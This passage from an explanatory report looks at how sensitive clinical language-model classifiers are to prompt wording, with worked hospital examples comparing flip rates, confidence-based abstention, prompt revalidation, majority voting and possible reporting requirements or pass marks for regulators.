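A stability test would be more valuable if it could also help the hospital decide which answers to trust. Kolbeinsson and colleagues suggest, but did not test, abstaining on cases that are both uncertain and sensitive to the prompt. They draw an analogy with combining several models and trusting the answers on which the models agree.

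Testing prompt stability is worth the extra runs only if instability identifies errors that the confidence score would miss. The hospital can check this on its labelled notes. Suppose the 48 notes that flipped under at least one paraphrase are distributed as follows.

| | Stable notes | Errors among them | Unstable notes | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High and middle bands | 132 | 17 | 28 | 11 |
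| Low band | 20 | 7 | 20 | 13 |

If the system abstains on the low band and on every unstable note, it answers 132 notes and gets 115 right, or 87.1%. A fair comparison selects the same number of notes by confidence alone. The hospital would accept all 100 answers in the high band, of which 90 are right, and 32 from the middle band, where 70% are right. If it picked those 32 at random, it would expect about 112 right answers, or 85.2%.

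Kolbeinsson and colleagues suggest a milder rule, under which the system would abstain only on the 20 notes that are both unstable and in the low band. It would then answer 180 notes and get 145 right (80.6%), compared with 78.9% for confidence alone at the same coverage.

In both cases the gain is about 2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. If the hospital removed 28 middle-band notes at random, it would catch at least 11 errors about 12% of the time. The hospital would need several hundred more labelled notes to be reasonably sure that instability adds anything. Even if the gain is real, 17 of the 132 accepted answers are still wrong, because the model makes those mistakes under every wording tested.

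Using instability as a reason to abstain also takes more runs than a one-off test, because the hospital has to run all four wordings on every new note. For 3,000 notes, that means 12,000 runs instead of 3,000. The hospital could use the same number of runs to repeat the original prompt four times per note and measure agreement, so paraphrases would need to outperform that method.

Testing paraphrases is most promising when a model has no good confidence score, as with the commercially hosted models in the Century Health study. There may be less to gain when token probabilities are available. In the X-ray study, uncertainty already identified many of the questions whose answers flipped.

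### Alternatives to a stability test

The strongest alternative is to **freeze the prompt and revalidate after every change**. Revalidation covers new instructions and new models as well as paraphrases, and it measures accuracy directly. Once the hospital has its labelled notes, testing a new prompt takes no new labels and only 200 runs, fewer than the stability test needs.

The hospital should still compare the old and new answers note by note. If the two prompts are about equally accurate, the 95% margin around the change in accuracy is roughly

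1.96 × √(share of answers that changed / number of notes)

If the old and new prompts are tested on the same 200 notes, the margin of error on the change in accuracy is 4.8 percentage points when 12% of the answers changed, and 2 points when 2% did. Testing each prompt on a separate set of 200 notes would give a margin of more than 8 points. Revalidating on the same notes also gives the flip rate between the prompts without extra testing, and a low flip rate makes the estimated change in accuracy more precise.

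The comparison also makes it practical to use fresh notes, which the hospital will need if the original 200 go out of date or if staff have used them to tune the prompt. On a yes-or-no question, only the notes with changed answers can affect the difference in accuracy. If the answers change for 24 of 200 new notes, a neurologist can read those 24 in two hours and calculate exactly how much accuracy rose or fell across the 200. Reading all of them would take almost 17 hours.

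Freezing the prompt works only for someone who controls it. A hospital can't freeze a vendor's default prompt unless the contract allows it, and nobody can freeze the questions that clinicians type into a chat window. For those products, evaluators have to test a range of wordings in advance. Workum and colleagues recommend monitoring because updates can change a model's performance. Monitoring can help, but it detects problems only after people have started using the answers.

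The hospital could reduce instability, rather than measure it, by taking the majority answer from the original prompt and its three paraphrases. On the 200 notes, the majority would match the original answer on 182, including 30 where one paraphrase gives a different answer. It would overturn the original answer on the 6 notes where all three paraphrases differ from it. The other 12 would be ties, which the hospital could send to a neurologist. Replacing one of the four prompts could turn a three-to-one majority into a tie but couldn't reverse it.

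Like abstaining on unstable notes, voting takes four runs per note. It also can't correct an error that all the wordings share. The hospital would have to validate the combined system separately, since its accuracy could be higher or lower than the original prompt's.

Validation studies should report accuracy across a set of prompts, an approach Mizrahi and colleagues argued for in 2024. According to Kolbeinsson and colleagues, they found that rewording the instructions could greatly change models' scores and ranking, and they proposed reporting the maximum score, the average and a combination of the two. Cao and colleagues examined the worst wording for each question and, according to Alkaeed and colleagues, found swings in performance of up to 45%. Neither result comes from clinical notes.

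Reporting each prompt's accuracy is better than reporting a flip rate for finding a harmful wording. If four prompts score 76%, 77%, 75% and 64%, readers can see that the fourth is the one to avoid. A flip rate would show that the fourth prompt changes at least 12% of the first one's answers, but not that it makes the answers worse.

Accuracy across prompts can't replace the flip rate, because four prompts that each score 76% can still give different answers to many of the notes. It also requires labels, which the flip rate doesn't. A hospital with labelled notes can calculate both from the same runs.

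### A duty to report or a pass mark

If stability belongs in validation, journals or regulators could require developers to report it, or they could set a maximum flip rate. Setting a maximum would need much more groundwork, as the table shows.

| | Duty to report | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | Their full text and who wrote them | A common procedure that developers can't tailor to their own product |
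| Measure | A clear definition, such as the mean flip rate | The same definition for everyone |
| Random variation | Results from rerunning identical prompts | An agreed way to allow for it |
| Accuracy | The figure for every wording | A minimum level as well |
| Number of notes | The number used | Enough to show that the true rate is below the mark |
| Evidence of harm | None | Some basis for choosing the number |

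A requirement to report prompt stability could begin with existing tools. The choice of measure may not be a serious obstacle, because Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that their flip rate closely tracked the ProSA framework's score in a small check with five prompts and 50 cases. Choosing the paraphrases is a bigger problem. A developer who changes "Answer yes or no" to "Reply yes or no" will probably report a lower flip rate than one who uses a hospital's own templates. Publishing the wordings lets readers see this difference, but it doesn't make the two rates comparable. Authors have often left out even their main prompt, so a new checklist item wouldn't by itself guarantee much better reporting.

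A pass mark for stability alone could do harm because it would give developers a reason to accept worse answers in return for steadier ones, as happened in the Century Health search with Llama-4 Maverick. Requiring a minimum accuracy would limit the loss of accuracy, but developers could still give up any accuracy above the minimum.

Small samples also make a low limit hard to enforce. The hospital's limit of 4 changed answers in 200 is an observed rate of 2%, but a prompt that just meets it could have a true rate of about 5%. The hospital could show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2% only if a paraphrase changed none of the 200 answers.

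The hardest part would be justifying a specific limit on the flip rate. No study covered here links a given flip rate to patient harm or to wrong findings from a register, so a regulator that chose 2% over 5% would be guessing. The right limit would also depend on the use, as it does for accuracy.

Century Health takes a position between the two for its own releases, giving prompts with high flip rates an additional review before deployment. Kolbeinsson and colleagues don't specify what flip rate counts as high.

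A hospital can choose the trigger for such a review based on how much time its staff have. If a new prompt changes the results for 2% of the notes in a 3,000-note register, a neurologist needs about five hours to read the 60 affected notes. If it changes 12%, reading the 360 notes takes 30 hours, and the hospital may prefer to keep the old prompt.
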